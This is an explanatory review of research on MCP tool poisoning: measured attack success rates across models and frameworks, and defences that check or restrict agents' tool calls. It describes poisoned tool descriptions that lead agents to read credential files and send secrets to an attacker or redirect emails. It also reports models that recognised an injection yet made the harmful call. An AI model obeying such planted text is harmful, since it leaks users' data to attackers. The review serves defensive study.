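Since 2025, several research groups have connected agents to tools with planted instructions and counted how often the agents obeyed. The published rates range from below 1% to 100%. Much of this spread comes from differences between models, but some comes from what each study counted as a successful attack.

### Where a server's text reaches the model

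An MCP server can put text into the model's input through a tool's description, input definitions and results. The input definitions are easy to overlook. They can include a description of each argument, such as "city and country" for a `get_weather` tool, and the model reads those descriptions too.

The model usually receives tool descriptions and input definitions when the harness loads the tool list, before it has called anything. A poisoned tool can therefore affect an agent that never calls it. Loading definitions on demand, as Executor can, should reduce this exposure somewhat.

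Tool results, including error messages, arrive only after a call, but more people can tamper with them than with tool descriptions. An attacker generally has to control the server to poison a description, but may be able to poison a result just by writing a web page or a GitHub issue that a legitimate server later fetches.

### The first demonstrations and MCPTox

The name "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, published on April 1, 2025 by Invariant Labs, a company that develops security software for agents. The notification describes two attacks on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Both used a tool that supposedly added two numbers.

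In one attack, the tool's description led the agent to read a credentials file and a private key, then send their contents to the malicious server as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window hid the key even when expanded. In the other attack, the agent was connected to both the malicious server and a trusted server with an email tool. The malicious tool's description led the agent to send every email to the attacker, even if the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing, and it does not require the agent to call the malicious tool.

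*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) measured how often such attacks work. It used 353 genuine tools from 45 real, benign MCP servers to build 1,348 test cases, each of which added a poisoned tool to a server's genuine ones. The user made an ordinary request, and the poisoned tool's description tried to make the agent misuse a genuine tool. An attack counted as successful if the agent requested the harmful call. The success rate averaged 36.5% across 20 model settings and ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

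The most effective attacks changed one argument of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. A schema check would rarely catch such a change. These attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for the two kinds that made the agent call an unrelated tool.

Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often easier to fool. They suggest that these models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%.

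Wang and colleagues also took attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. The attacks' success rate against Qwen3-8b fell to 0.1% or less. A model's score on one kind of injection may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

MCPTox tested models, but developers usually build a harness from a library called an agent framework, which might add some protection. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested this by running the same attacks through 11 frameworks and, for comparison, through OpenAI's API with no framework.

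Each run connected an agent to a malicious server and to a legitimate one with tools for files and web requests. A shared folder contained a file with a planted secret. The user asked for something harmless, while the malicious server's text was written to make the agent send the secret to an outside address. A separate web server at that address recorded whatever it received. A run counted as a successful attack if the agent read the planted file, if its tool calls contained the secret or the attacker's address, or if the web server received a request.

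With 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, the researchers planned 12 × 18 × 45 = 9,720 runs. They skipped 268, and another 237 ended in errors, leaving 9,215 valid runs. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of them, or 22.9%. Dividing by all 9,720 planned runs would lower the rate to 21.7% by counting runs that never took place as failed attacks. The errors make little difference, since the rate is 22.4% if they all count as failed attacks and 24.9% if they all count as successes.

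A second full set of runs changed the overall rate by 0.1 percentage points. Shaikh and Montaruli also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand and found their automatic verdicts reliable.

### What the frameworks contributed

Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 setups. One of the nine was OpenAI's API without a framework, at 25.3%, so the other eight gave about as much protection as no framework. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found that none of them checked tool descriptions before passing them to the model.

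Three frameworks fell outside this range, none of them because of a deliberate defence:

- **AG2 (4.6%).** The part of AG2 that carries out tool calls rarely completed the outgoing request, and nothing ever reached the attacker's address. The models still requested harmful calls, so a different setup might have carried them out.
- **Pydantic AI (16.6%).** In 14 scenarios the malicious tool had the same name as a legitimate one. Pydantic AI refuses to register duplicate names, so 250 runs stopped before the model received anything, and the researchers scored them as resistance. Without those runs the rate would be 123 out of 492, or 25%, in line with the other frameworks.
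- **smolagents (34.4%).** Here the model calls tools by writing Python. Shaikh and Montaruli think this gets around safety training that dealt with structured tool definitions.

The smolagents result raises some concern about code execution, since Cloudflare's Code Mode also presents tool descriptions as text inside code. But the result comes from a single framework that differs from the others in several ways, and the researchers didn't test their explanation separately.

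The duplicate names also affected five frameworks inside the range, including LangChain and smolagents. Their connectors would have failed or dropped one of the tools, so the researchers used their own code to merge the two servers' tools and keep the malicious version whenever names clashed. A developer using those connectors unchanged might get an error instead of an attack.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that all the resistance they observed came from the models. This is roughly right for the averages, but too strong for individual models. Across the nine similar frameworks, the rate varied by 36.5 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick and by 10.2 for the median model. Other work is also consistent with the averages. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites *Safety Under Scaffolding*, in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variance. When choosing a framework for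 a particular model, it is still worth testing the two together.

### Differences between models

The choice of model mattered far more. These are eight of the 18:

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
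| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Newer Claude models did much better than older ones, but Mistral's newer large model did twice as badly as its predecessor. So more capable models aren't always easier to fool, though the MCPTox results might suggest they are, and newer versions aren't always safer. Shaikh and Montaruli think the difference most likely comes from how much each company has invested in this kind of training, though they couldn't observe that directly.

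Open refusals have become more common. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 runs, or 42%, citing the poisoned description. But in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A harness that looked only for warnings in the model's output would have misclassified these four attacks as failures.

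The figure for Claude Fable 5 leaves out about 70 runs in which the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced any output. The attack failed in those runs too, but so, presumably, did the user's harmless task.

Some models may have low rates because they are bad at calling tools rather than because they resist attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so their results can't distinguish the two. Poor tool calling may explain why attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% in their experiments. Its rate was also identical in all nine similar frameworks, as would be expected if it rarely managed a tool call in any of them.

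### Requested calls and stolen secrets

An attack can still fail after the model requests a harmful call. The harness may not send the call, the tool may not work, or the agent may contact the attacker without including the secret. Counting requests includes these failures, so it gives a rate at least as high as counting thefts in the same runs.

Shaikh and Montaruli divided their 2,113 successes by the strongest evidence available for each:

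| Evidence | Runs | Share of successes | Share of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful tool call, but nothing arrived at the attacker's address | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| A request arrived without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The secret arrived | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The attack success rate in this experiment could therefore be reported as 22.9% if success means making the agent act, 8.1% if it means contact with the attacker's address, or 2.8% if it means verified theft.

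The 2.8% figure probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of the runs in the first row, the agent sent its call to a tool on the malicious server. The test version of that tool recorded the call and returned a dummy reply without contacting the attacker's address. A real attacker running the server would have received everything in the call, including the secret if it was there. The 22.9% figure, however, includes 290 runs in which the agent read the planted file but sent nothing over the network.

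MCPTox's well-known 72.8% is the attack success rate for its most vulnerable model, so the comparable figure in the newer study is Amazon Nova Pro's 49.7%. The average rate is 36.5% in MCPTox and 22.9% in the newer study. The difference in how the studies count successes probably explains only part of this gap, since most of the successes in the newer study are also tool calls without a confirmed theft, and the models and scenarios differ too. MCPTox was stricter in one respect, because it counted an attack as a failure if the agent called the poisoned tool itself instead of a genuine one, which happened in 18.9% of failed attacks.

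A badly written success criterion can also cause harmless behavior to be counted as an attack. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, audited their own earlier experiment and found that the grading program used the label "poisoned" when deciding whether an attack had succeeded. If an agent did what the user asked with two authorized tools, the program recorded a normal result when the tools' descriptions were clean and a successful attack when they were poisoned. After correcting this, they reclassified 58 supposed attacks or attempts as harmless, authorized work, which left three verified transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorized forwarding.

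The experiment was also much smaller than it looked. Its 10,200 recorded runs contained only 180 different requests, each repeated dozens of times with the models set to give the same answer every time. Ahmed and Abbas recommend that other studies keep the agent's behaviour fixed, change only the label, and check whether the verdict changes.

### Scanning descriptions for instructions

Since no framework checked tool descriptions, Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner to find out how much a check would help. It looks for phrases typical of instructions, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44.4%) and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 descriptions from public and test servers (7.2%). The checks for encoded text and long descriptions caught nothing that the search for instruction phrases had missed.

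Some of the missed attacks weren't in a description, so no description scanner could have found them. Others used wording that the patterns didn't cover. The 44.4% is a share of scenarios, and the scanner might have prevented a higher or lower share of successful attacks.

False alarms are hard to avoid because descriptions of harmless tools also contain instructions. Six of the nine flagged descriptions included instructions to use another tool from the same server in certain cases, which is helpful advice. At a false-alarm rate of 7.2%, a catalogue of 100 harmless tools would produce about seven warnings.

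In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a much worse scanner. It flagged 85.53% of harmless descriptions, which makes it useless for this purpose.

### The vendors' replies

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP software libraries replied that the host application should protect users by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, which received two of the reports, said its library is meant to pass on information exactly as the server supplies it: "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation."

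Microsoft responded on behalf of AutoGen, a framework related to AG2 but separate from the version in the experiment. It pointed out that the attacker must already control the MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The company behind Haystack took a similar view, comparing an MCP server to any other outside service that a user should vet, but it agreed to clarify its documentation.

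The vendors' argument is reasonable for servers that are malicious from the start, since installing any untrustworthy program is dangerous. It is weaker for a server that changes its tool descriptions after approval, and it doesn't cover a trustworthy server that returns text written by a stranger.

### Other experiments with high success rates

Hu and colleagues studied an attack in which the agent completes the user's task normally and then makes one extra call, to a logging tool that belongs to the attacker. They tested it with four models and five MCP servers, and counted it as successful if the agent made the extra call after its last legitimate one. In the 18 combinations of model and server in which the tools worked properly, the success rate ranged from 62.64% to 100%. The logged information was mostly accurate. In 16 of the 18 combinations, the share of completed tasks changed by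 at most 6.63 percentage points, so a user who judged the agent by its answers might not notice the attack.

These rates are much higher than those in the cross-framework study, partly because the models were older, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. But the attack success rate also differed for GPT-OSS-120B, which appears in both studies. It was 38.1% in the cross-framework study and at least 62.64% wherever the model had valid results in this one. Hu and colleagues had compared wordings and placements before their main tests, which may account for some of the difference. Their goal was also easier, since the agent only had to call a tool that was openly available.

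Newer models also resist some kinds of attack better than others. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to an agent, and counted how often the agent called a malicious tool. Two attacks that exploited the way WebMCP registers tools succeeded every time against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and averaged 94% and 100% against three newer models. Attacks that relied on the wording of tool descriptions often became less effective. One attack's success rate fell from 74% to 59%, and another's from 35% to 17%. Better training may help a model recognize suspicious text, but it helps little when nothing in the tool list distinguishes the malicious tool from the one the task requires.

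Another widely repeated figure comes from *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), which found that attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time when an agent was connected to five servers and one was compromised. The success rate was 47.8% with one server, 58.4% with two and 67.1% with three. Some accounts wrongly attribute the 78.3% figure to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

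The risk plausibly grows with each additional server, because a malicious server then has more tools and data to exploit. The exact figure is a poor guide to current agents because Maloyan and Namiot tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all models from 2024. They also report analysing version 1.0 of the MCP specification, from December 2024, but MCP has no version with that number or date.

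### What fixed scenarios leave out

The cross-framework study used 45 prepared scenarios, with the same text for every model. This makes the comparison fair, but a real attacker who fails with one wording can try another. MCPTox acknowledges that its attacks are also generic and were not tuned to defeat a particular defence. In the October 2025 study of 12 published defences, researchers did tune their attacks, and they got past all 12.

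Shaikh and Montaruli add that their scenarios come from published techniques, which a model may have seen in training. A low rate could then be partly due to the model's familiarity with those attacks.

Their tests also lasted for only one user request, so they would miss attacks by servers that behave honestly at first and turn malicious later. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) examined such attacks and found that six leading agents were substantially vulnerable to some versions.

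A success rate from fixed scenarios is closer to a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve against the same setup. It doesn't measure an ordinary user's risk of attack, which depends on how often users connect to malicious servers. The 12 frameworks are libraries, so the results don't carry over directly to finished products such as Claude Code, which may check an action after the model requests it.

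### Adaptive attacks on newer models

Anthropic's tests include attackers who adapt and try repeatedly. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

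If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have an 86% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, since 1 − 0.822¹⁰ ≈ 0.86. The measured figure was still below 86% after 200 attempts. The attempts were therefore not independent, and some situations were probably much easier to exploit than others. A user in one of the easier situations faces a higher risk than the average rate suggests.

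Newer models have improved on these results, at least in coding. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarized Anthropic's June report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The 0.41% is close to Fable 5's 0.4% in the cross-framework study, but the two tests are too different for the match to mean much. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company.

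Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) states that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test. Anthropic chooses which of its own tests to publish, but Shaikh and Montaruli independently measured low rates for recent Claude models, which makes the improvement more credible. Even the Fable 5 results are now dated, because Anthropic announced a newer version on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Opus 4.6 results differed greatly between coding and graphical interfaces, which is still a reason not to apply a model's coding score to an agent that browses the web.

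## Experiments on software that checks an agent's actions

Even the most resistant models in the tool-poisoning experiments sometimes obeyed a planted instruction, and a real attacker can keep trying. Several research groups therefore assume that the attacker has already misled the model, and test whether software between the model and its tools can still prevent harm. They need to measure how much of the user's own work the software blocks as well as how many harmful actions it blocks, because it could stop every harmful action by refusing all calls.

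### Eight rules for carrying out a call

Liu wrote eight rules that should hold even if the model does exactly what an attacker wants:

1. A tool's description can't give anyone permission to do anything.
2. A user's approval counts only if a matching grant already exists.
3. The software checks the resource the tool will actually use, whatever name the caller gave for it.
4. Grants, handles and saved approvals work only for the caller they belong to.
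5. Each call must stay within the operation, scopes and resource of a grant that is still in force.
6. When data moves through an explicit transfer, the software checks who owns it, whether its handle is still live, and whether the destination accepts that kind of data.
7. Each refusal leaves a log entry about that particular attempt.
8. Each request carries the correct protocol information, and an approval works once, for one request.

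The core of these rules is the test for a valid grant. Suppose caller *p* requests operation *c* on resource *r* at time *t*, and the operation needs the set of scopes *S*. If *G(t)* is the set of grants active at that time, the test is:

```
valid(p, c, S, r, t)  ⇔  ∃ g ∈ G(t):  caller(g) = p  ∧  operation(g) = c
                                      ∧  S ⊆ scopes(g)  ∧  resource(g) = r

allow  ⇒  valid(p, c, S, r, t)  ∧  (approval not needed  ∨  approval given)
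```

For a call to succeed, a single active grant must match the caller, the operation, the scopes and the resource. Some operations also need approval, but approval can't replace a missing grant. For example, suppose a user may read a calendar note, and a poisoned description leads the agent to request that a secret be sent to a stranger. Even if the user clicks "approve", the call fails because no grant covers that destination. The test also allows an assistant with a grant for a manager's note to read it, although a check on ownership alone would refuse.

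### Two systems with the same rules

Liu built the rules into two systems. The first is a central runtime that keeps the grants, data and tasks in a single program. The second splits the work between a gateway and the service behind it. The gateway verifies the caller, the approval and the protocol information, and the service identifies the real resource and looks for a grant. A script then attempted 18 violations and 25 legitimate workflows. A violation counted as successful if protected data reached the wrong caller or destination, a forbidden write occurred, or the server accepted a request or revealed a tool that the rules should have withheld.

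| Setup | Violations that succeeded, of 18 | Legitimate workflows completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No checks on execution | 18 | 25 |
| Description scanning, ownership and protocol checks; every prompt approved | 11 | 24 |
| The same checks; every risky prompt declined | 3 | 14 |
| Central runtime with the eight rules | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway with the eight rules | 0 | 25 |

The middle rows show how little a prompt achieves when the person answers every one the same way. Declining everything stopped most of the attacks, along with nearly half the work. (One attack in that row was inconclusive, because declining also prevented a legitimate step that the attack needed.)

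The checks add very little delay. Copying a file through a real MCP server took about 2.28 milliseconds without them. The gateway design added 0.03 to 0.10 milliseconds, and the central runtime added 0.26 to 0.31. By comparison, a typical request to OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol took 4.6 seconds. Memory is a bigger concern for the central runtime, which keeps every task and log entry. Its memory use grew by 7.7 MB over 1,000 workflows, compared with 0.7 MB for the gateway design.

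### Live models on AgentDojo

The script shows what happens when a model attempts an attack, but not how the rules affect a model's ordinary work. Liu therefore ran gpt-6.1-sol and deepseek-v4-pro on 24 AgentDojo tasks, with attack text planted in the simulated data. Both systems received a grant for every read-only tool and for the exact changes made in the benchmark's own solution to each task.

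The attack text reached the GPT model in 141 of 144 sessions, and the model never acted on it. DeepSeek acted on one kind of attack text, which presented the attacker's goal as an unfinished part of the user's task. Without checks, it achieved the attacker's goal in four of 17 sessions. In one it transferred money to the attacker, and in another it sent a colleague a phishing link. With the checks on, DeepSeek made ten calls toward such goals, and the two systems blocked all ten. Ten calls by one model are weak evidence that the checks work, and the difference in completed attacks was not statistically significant.

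A follow-up used 24 new tasks, three other models and an attacker who could rewrite a failed attack once. None of the models attempted the attacker's goal, even without checks, so the follow-up couldn't test the protection. On tasks without an attack, the completion rate was about ten percentage points lower with checks. The models completed 68 of 69 sessions without checks, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with the central runtime.

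Many of the refused calls in the first study differed from the benchmark's solution in a date, a meeting title or a channel name. Liu later examined 241 refused writes from both studies and found that 219 differed from the solution in substance, while only one was demonstrably equivalent. More forgiving rules for formats and capital letters would have allowed none of the 241. But the benchmark's solution is only one way to do a task. A user may not care what the agent calls a meeting, but a grant copied from the solution can't leave the title open.

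### Why the two systems agreed

Liu gave both systems the same grants, data labels and destination policies, and wrote both to follow the same eight rules. If neither contains mistakes, they must give the same answer to the same request. Over 1,012 live calls, neither broke the grant rule.

The agreement doesn't independently confirm that the eight rules are the right ones, because both systems would miss any attack the rules don't cover. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) found something similar in *ToolGuardian*. They applied the same policy separately with a logic program, hand-written scoring code and a language model. Given the same facts about the tools and the task, all three judged 20 test scenarios correctly. Results became much worse when they removed the rules about combining tools and about tools whose behavior doesn't match their declarations.

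### Gaps in Liu's evidence

Liu built only 18 violations, all based on known weaknesses that the rules address. A perfect score on them shows that the code does what its author intended, but not how often the systems would stop an attack nobody had anticipated.

The test set doesn't exercise every check. Liu removed 16 checks from the central runtime, one at a time, and reran all the cases. Removing the grant check let six more attacks through, and removing any of eight others let through one or two. Removing any of the remaining seven let no more attacks through. Separate tests showed that six of those seven do prevent failures. One, for example, prevents a read of the wrong file, which could happen if the runtime relied on the caller's name for the file. The seventh is the log, which records attacks but doesn't stop them.

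Both systems also trust their adapters, the code that connects them to each service. An adapter declares which scopes an operation needs and reports which resource it will use. If it reports one file and opens another, the grant test checks the wrong file. In the central runtime, a malicious adapter runs in the same process as the checks and could change the grants. Liu excludes such adapters from the threat model, so the results don't cover an unfamiliar MCP server whose author writes its adapter.

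The most serious gap, which affects any system that judges each call separately, is that an agent can send sensitive text to a permitted destination as an ordinary argument. When Liu tested both systems with real MCP servers on an isolated network, both systems let the agent copy a secret to a permitted file or web address, just as an unprotected agent could.

Liu also tried having the software return a handle in place of the secret text, much as Fides hides text in variables. The agent could pass the handle to a permitted destination without reading the secret. This stopped the leak and still let the agent send unrelated notes. But it didn't help when the agent already knew the secret from another source, and the software refused to display a confidential note to a user who legitimately asked for it. All the designs Liu tested released a secret if its label was missing or wrong.

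### Portico: what withdrawing a permission achieves

The grants in Liu's tests could expire, but most of the tests didn't depend on when they expired. Santos-Grueiro's system, Portico, focuses on timing by withdrawing temporary permissions once a subtask ends. To isolate the effect of withdrawing permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a copy that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them.

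In ten runs, both versions completed the task. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, Portico refused every time, while the copy always allowed it. In a second test, the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder 30B used a permission properly once and then received a hostile instruction to use it again. The six attempts at reuse involved changing files, altering version-control data and contacting outside servers. The copy carried out all six, while Portico carried out none of them.

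With Portico, the agent also took no forbidden actions in 85 runs designed to tempt it with off-limits resources, while an ordinary sandbox allowed at least one in 86% of runs. This comparison favours Portico because it enforced the same written policy that the scorer used to identify violations. The tests of withdrawn permissions are more convincing because their scoring used a separate file that Portico never read. In the main test on real software projects, even an agent with unrestricted access did nothing forbidden, so that test showed only that Portico works on real code.

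Agents complete less work under Portico's protection. On 37 coding tasks, each repeated five times, agents finished 87% of runs with Portico, compared with 97% with a fixed list of allowed tools or an ordinary sandbox. With a stricter version that could never extend its initial permissions, they finished only 21%, so most of Portico's usefulness comes from granting the right extra permissions on request. In additional tests on real projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with Portico and all 42 with a version that never withdrew permissions. Some policies withdrew a permission too early or gave the agent no way to get it back, and some models didn't request it again.

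### ChainCaps: permissions that shrink as tools are combined

Portico limits how long an agent may use a file, but not where the contents go afterwards. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, attach permissions to the data instead. Each value has a budget, the set of destinations it may still reach. If a tool *t* combines inputs *x₁* to *xₖ* into an output *y*, the output's budget is:

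```
B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)
```

A tool's manifest is a file that describes what the tool may read and where it may send data. *Pass(t)* is the widest budget that the manifest allows for the tool's outputs. Suppose an agent summarizes a salary spreadsheet together with a public web page. The salaries may go to the user's screen but not into an email, while the web page may go anywhere. The intersection of these budgets leaves only the screen, so ChainCaps shows the summary to the user and blocks the email.

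An intersection can never add a destination, so no sequence of tools can restore one that an input lacked. Jiang and colleagues prove this assuming that the manifests are correct and that the data passes through their MCP proxy, where ChainCaps can track it. The proof doesn't cover deliberate exceptions, which the proxy allows through a signed, single-use release.

The data also passes through the model, and the proxy can't tell which parts of the conversation the model used when it wrote an argument for a tool call. The proxy therefore assumes that everything in the model's context contributed. After the agent has read one restricted file, the proxy applies that file's restriction to everything the agent writes.

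Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if restricted data reached a destination outside its budget or was used to authorize an action there. ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from 25.2–67.8%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%. The models still completed 96–100% of the ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used shell commands or scripts, whose effects the proxy can't fully observe.

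These results used carefully written manifests. In a separate test, manifests written by experts blocked every attack without blocking any ordinary tasks. Manifests written with a checklist blocked 90.9% of attacks. Naive manifests blocked only 27.3% of attacks and also stopped half the ordinary tasks.

Liu's tests suggest that the ordinary tasks may also have been fairly easy. Liu ran the unmodified ChainCaps server with its default labels on a few workflows chosen to probe this kind of boundary. It stopped the agent from copying a secret to a file or a website, which both of Liu's own systems had allowed. But it also refused three of five legitimate workflows. Two only sent an unrelated note after the agent had read the secret, and the third copied the secret to a private file where it was allowed to go. Jiang and colleagues report a similar problem on their harder tasks, where ChainCaps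 wrongly interfered in 45% of cases, or 20% if it cleared its conversation record between tasks.

### AgentBound: permissions for MCP servers

Liu's systems and ChainCaps rely on what a server declares, so they have trouble with a dishonest one. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the server program itself, using a permission system borrowed from Android phones. A manifest lists the general abilities a server needs, such as reading files or using the network, and the user approves particular folders and web addresses. AgentBound runs the server in a container that blocks everything else. If a maps server's code secretly switches to an attacker's address, the connection fails.

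Few MCP servers come with a manifest, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests from the source code of 296 popular servers. They asked the developers of 96 servers to check the results, but about three-quarters never answered. They report that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, apparently based on 17 that developers accepted and four they rejected. In a more careful comparison with manifests written by hand, 28 of 48 matched exactly, and most of the others had a single error. The errors were usually omissions, which would make a server fail at a legitimate task rather than give it too much access.

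AgentBound blocked the nine attacks in its tests that tried to use files, commands or network addresses outside a server's permissions, but it couldn't stop attacks that stayed within those permissions. In one, a poisoned description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments through another server's legitimate payment tool. The container allowed this because the payment tool was contacting the address it always contacts. Bühler and colleagues measured delay (a few hundred milliseconds to start a server and under one millisecond for each later operation) but not how many user tasks an agent could still complete.

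### The Open Agent Passport and its 0%

A payment limit could have helped with the cryptocurrency attack. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a signed record of what an agent may do, with limits such as a maximum payment or a list of permitted recipients. The harness checks every tool call against this record before running it, and refuses the call if the checking service is unavailable. The check takes about 53 milliseconds, plus the time to reach the service.

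Uchibeke's company, APort, invited the public to try to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorized transfers, and offered a $5,000 prize at the hardest level. At the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost anything, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded, while none of the 879 attempts at the hardest level did.

However, the passport at the hardest level gave the agent no capabilities and a payment limit of $0, so no transfer could have succeeded, even one requested by an honest customer. People with a financial motive failed in 879 attempts to get around the check, but this doesn't show that a policy loose enough for a working bank would have stopped them. Participants also chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed.

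The contest's records contain some better evidence. Across all levels, the software refused 412 requests because the recipient was forbidden, so limits finer than a total ban did have an effect. Uchibeke doesn't report how many legitimate transfers the same limits would have allowed. The passport also checks each call separately, so an attacker could split a large transfer into several small ones. A planned version will keep running totals.

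### IsolateGPT: separating applications

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) limits what one application's text can influence, whereas the other designs check what an agent does with its tools. Each application runs in a separate process with its own model and memory. A trusted component called the hub passes requests between applications.

Suppose a user wants to email a report stored on a cloud drive. The email application can't contact the drive directly, so it sends a request to the hub, which compares it with the plan the hub made before any application ran. The hub then forwards the request in a fixed format and warns the user if it wasn't part of the plan. A hostile email may take over the email application, but it can't place instructions directly in the memory of the model that controls the drive.

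IsolateGPT completed the same benchmark tasks as a version without isolation, and took less than 30% longer on 75.73% of them. It doesn't try to prevent attacks within one application, so a hostile email could still mislead the model about other emails. It asks for the user's consent at three points in each exchange between applications, unless the user has stored a preference. The fixed format for these exchanges restricts dates and numbers well, but free text can still contain an instruction. In that case, the protection depends on someone reading the consent prompt.

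### What each design trusts and what it blocks

| Design | What it must trust | Useful work lost | Attackers who adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's two systems | Adapters, data labels, the caller's identity | None of 25 scripted workflows; about 10 points on live tasks | One rewrite per attack, but no model attempted the goal |
| Portico | The task's policy; that every call passes through it | 10 points on coding tasks | Fixed attacks only |
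| ChainCaps | Manifests; that the proxy can track the data | Up to 4% of ordinary tasks; far more when restricted and other data mix | 14 attacks, all blocked |
| AgentBound | Docker, the Linux kernel, the permissions the user approves | Not measured | Fixed attacks only |
| Open Agent Passport | The harness's check, the signing keys, the policy | Not measured; the strict policy allowed nothing | Human contestants, against that policy |
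| IsolateGPT | The hub, its model, the user's answers | None on its benchmarks, but slower | Fixed attacks only |

Every design moves trust from the model to something else, usually a policy that a person has to write. That is probably an improvement, because an engineer can read and test a policy, but people also make mistakes when they write policies. In the ChainCaps tests, the quality of the manifests mattered most. When Santos-Grueiro tested Portico with faulty policies, those that granted too little blocked legitimate work, and those that granted too much gave the agent more access from the start. Portico also applied a mistaken rule for extending permissions.

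The figures in the table can't be used to rank the designs, but Jiang and colleagues replayed their recorded attacks against simplified versions of Fides and of a system that isolates each tool call. On the runs from Claude Sonnet 4, ChainCaps blocked 58.9% of attacks, the simplified Fides 16.7%, and the simplified isolation system 8.3%. They warn that these were not the complete systems. AgentDojo could serve as a common test. Liu and the developers of Fides both used it, but with different models and policies.

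There is even less evidence on adaptive attackers. All 14 attacks on ChainCaps failed, including attempts to strip data of its restrictions and to reuse a release, but 14 is a small number. Rashidi notes that none of the isolation papers in the survey retested its own defence against an automated search for bypasses, a method that defeated most of the command filters in another study.

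## What scans of public tools and command filters have found

The tests of permission systems mostly used attacks that researchers had written. Other researchers have searched published MCP servers, lists of forbidden commands and agent skills for existing weaknesses. They report large totals, but most of these count scanner warnings, and people have checked only a small part by hand.

### How SCAN-MCP looks for risky combinations

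An ordinary code scanner tends to miss dangerous combinations of tools that are harmless on their own. It follows calls from one function to another, but these tools don't call each other. The model links them by using one after the other.

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, built a scanner, SCAN-MCP, to find such links within a single MCP server. Between April and July 2025 they collected 17,972 project records from GitHub and four MCP marketplaces. After they removed broken links, duplicates and projects without tools, 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools remained.

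SCAN-MCP works in three stages:

1. **Mapping tools to code.** It finds where a server registers each tool, and a language model proposes the function that carries the tool out. Ordinary software checks the proposal against the source code, then collects that function and the server's other functions that it calls. SCAN-MCP could not match 10.7% of the tools and left them out.
2. **Looking for dangerous paths.** For each tool, a model lists where outside data can enter and which risky operations the tool performs, such as running a command. It then takes every ordered pair of tools on the server and judges whether the first could produce something the second uses, such as a file, or create a condition the second needs. Ordinary software joins these pairs into chains of up to four tools. It keeps a chain only if it starts with untrusted input and ends in a risky operation.
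3. **Writing a report.** A model outlines an attack and names an effect that a tester could observe, such as a new file. SCAN-MCP counts this as a reported finding, although nobody has tried the attack yet.

The scan reported 27,123 findings, of which 18,701 involved one tool and 8,422 involved several. In one multi-tool case, one tool's filter blocked dangerous commands by their wording, but a second tool could write the same commands to a file that the first tool would then run.

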